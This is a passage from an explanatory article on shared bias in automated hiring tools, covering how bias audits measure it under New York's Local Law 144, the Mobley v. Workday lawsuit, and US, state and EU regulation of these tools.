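| Models with the discount | Group 2's places if everyone uses one of these biased models | If everyone uses the average | If everyone uses each person's highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 135 | 194 | 200 |
| All ten | 135 | 135 | 135 |

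Averaging the models' scores dilutes a bias that few models have but does not reduce one they all share, such as the penalty that ten recent language models applied to older applicants. Taking each person's highest score removes the bias as long as one model is free of it. However, it also favors whoever a model overrates the most, which is a serious drawback when some models make large errors.

The practical difficulty is getting the data. One employer may use a personality test and another social media profiles, and a central vendor would have to collect both. Hedden and Raghavan accept that this may not be worth the expense. They expect competition to limit the damage, because a firm that gathers new information can find good candidates whom the shared tool overlooks. That helps firms find good workers, but it doesn't ensure that many of those candidates come from the disadvantaged group.

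### Audits of each job and of the whole market

An audit changes who gets hired only if an employer acts on it, so its value depends on whether it measures the right thing. New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 requires employers to have an independent auditor test their automated hiring tools for bias. According to Bommasani and colleagues, the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers, and its worked example appears to pool all of that data. They recommend testing each position separately, because pooling hid large gaps at pymetrics.

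When positions have too few applicants from one group to test each position reliably, an auditor can measure the gap within each position and then average the gaps across similar positions.

Even an audit of one position can miss a large bias if it covers only the screening stage. Suppose a tool discounts group 2 by 15% and passes everyone who scores above 0.5. It passes 50% of group 1 and 41% of group 2, an impact ratio of 0.82, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If two employers with identical rankings then fill 400 places from the top of the list, R is 0.51. An audit of the people hired would detect this. If members of both groups applied everywhere, and each employer's hires met the 0.8 standard, R for the whole market would also be at least 0.8.

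Employers can also avoid the New York law. Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that employers have discretion over whether it covers them, so the absence of a published audit doesn't prove a violation. The penalty is up to $1,500 a day for each violation, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

None of these audits measures agreement between employers, which requires records of the same applicant at several of them. US companies with at least 100 employees report their workforce demographics to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), but only as totals that can't be linked to individual applicants. Vendors' market shares don't help much either, since one vendor's models may rate the same applicant differently and different vendors' models may make the same mistakes.

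Bommasani and colleagues suggest that agencies use their investigative powers to obtain vendors' records, which already cover many employers. If privacy rules prevent this, agencies could look for longer job searches in household surveys, although the surveys would not show whether screening tools were the cause.

They also ask legislators to consider giving researchers a legal right to hiring data. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a similar right to data from online platforms with at least 45 million users in the EU. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings will discourage vendors from sharing data voluntarily and employers from collecting information on race. A legal right would solve the problem of vendors not sharing data, but it would not make employers collect information on race. Without that information, no auditor can calculate R or compare how closely employers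 agree about each group.

Hedden and Raghavan see one advantage of a shared tool for auditing. When a single ranking decides who gets hired, an auditor can trace an unequal outcome to that ranking, whereas the outcome of many separate rankings also depends on how they interact. This helps only if the auditor can see the tool's scores.

### Courts and regulators

The main US test of a vendor's responsibility is *Mobley v. Workday*, in which job applicants are suing a software company over screening at many employers. In 2024 a federal court in northern California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Bot Mutiny reports that in May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join an age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. According to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*, in June 2026 the judge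 also allowed claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there.

The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group. It described itself as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". If the court agrees, the group's members would have to sue individually. Mills gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027.

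Like the matching models, the dispute depends partly on how similarly shared tools treat applicants across employers. The plaintiffs have a stronger case for suing together if Workday's tools produced similar results, but Workday argues that its customers use different features and settings. If the case continues, the court could order the company to produce records that show how similar the results were.

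Federal agencies are less likely to bring such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (Executive Order 14281). Under these rules, an employer can be liable for a practice that disadvantages one group, even if the employer didn't intend to discriminate. Applicants can still sue, because the order can't repeal Title VII, which includes this form of liability. But they usually lack the data on other applicants needed to show a gap between groups, whereas the EEOC can demand it.

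Some states have gone the other way. California's rules on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to these tools, require employers to keep the related records for four years, and let courts consider whether an employer tested its tool for bias. A vendor can also count as the employer's agent. Mills reports that a Connecticut law in force since October 1, 2026 bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. These rules give each employer a reason to check its own tool. The California records could also help researchers measure agreement, but the rules don't require anyone to link them across employers.

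The EU's AI Act classifies tools that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk. Their providers and users have duties including risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest, so the original date may no longer apply. The duties apply to each system separately, so an employer could meet all of them even if its tool rejected the same people as its competitors' tools.
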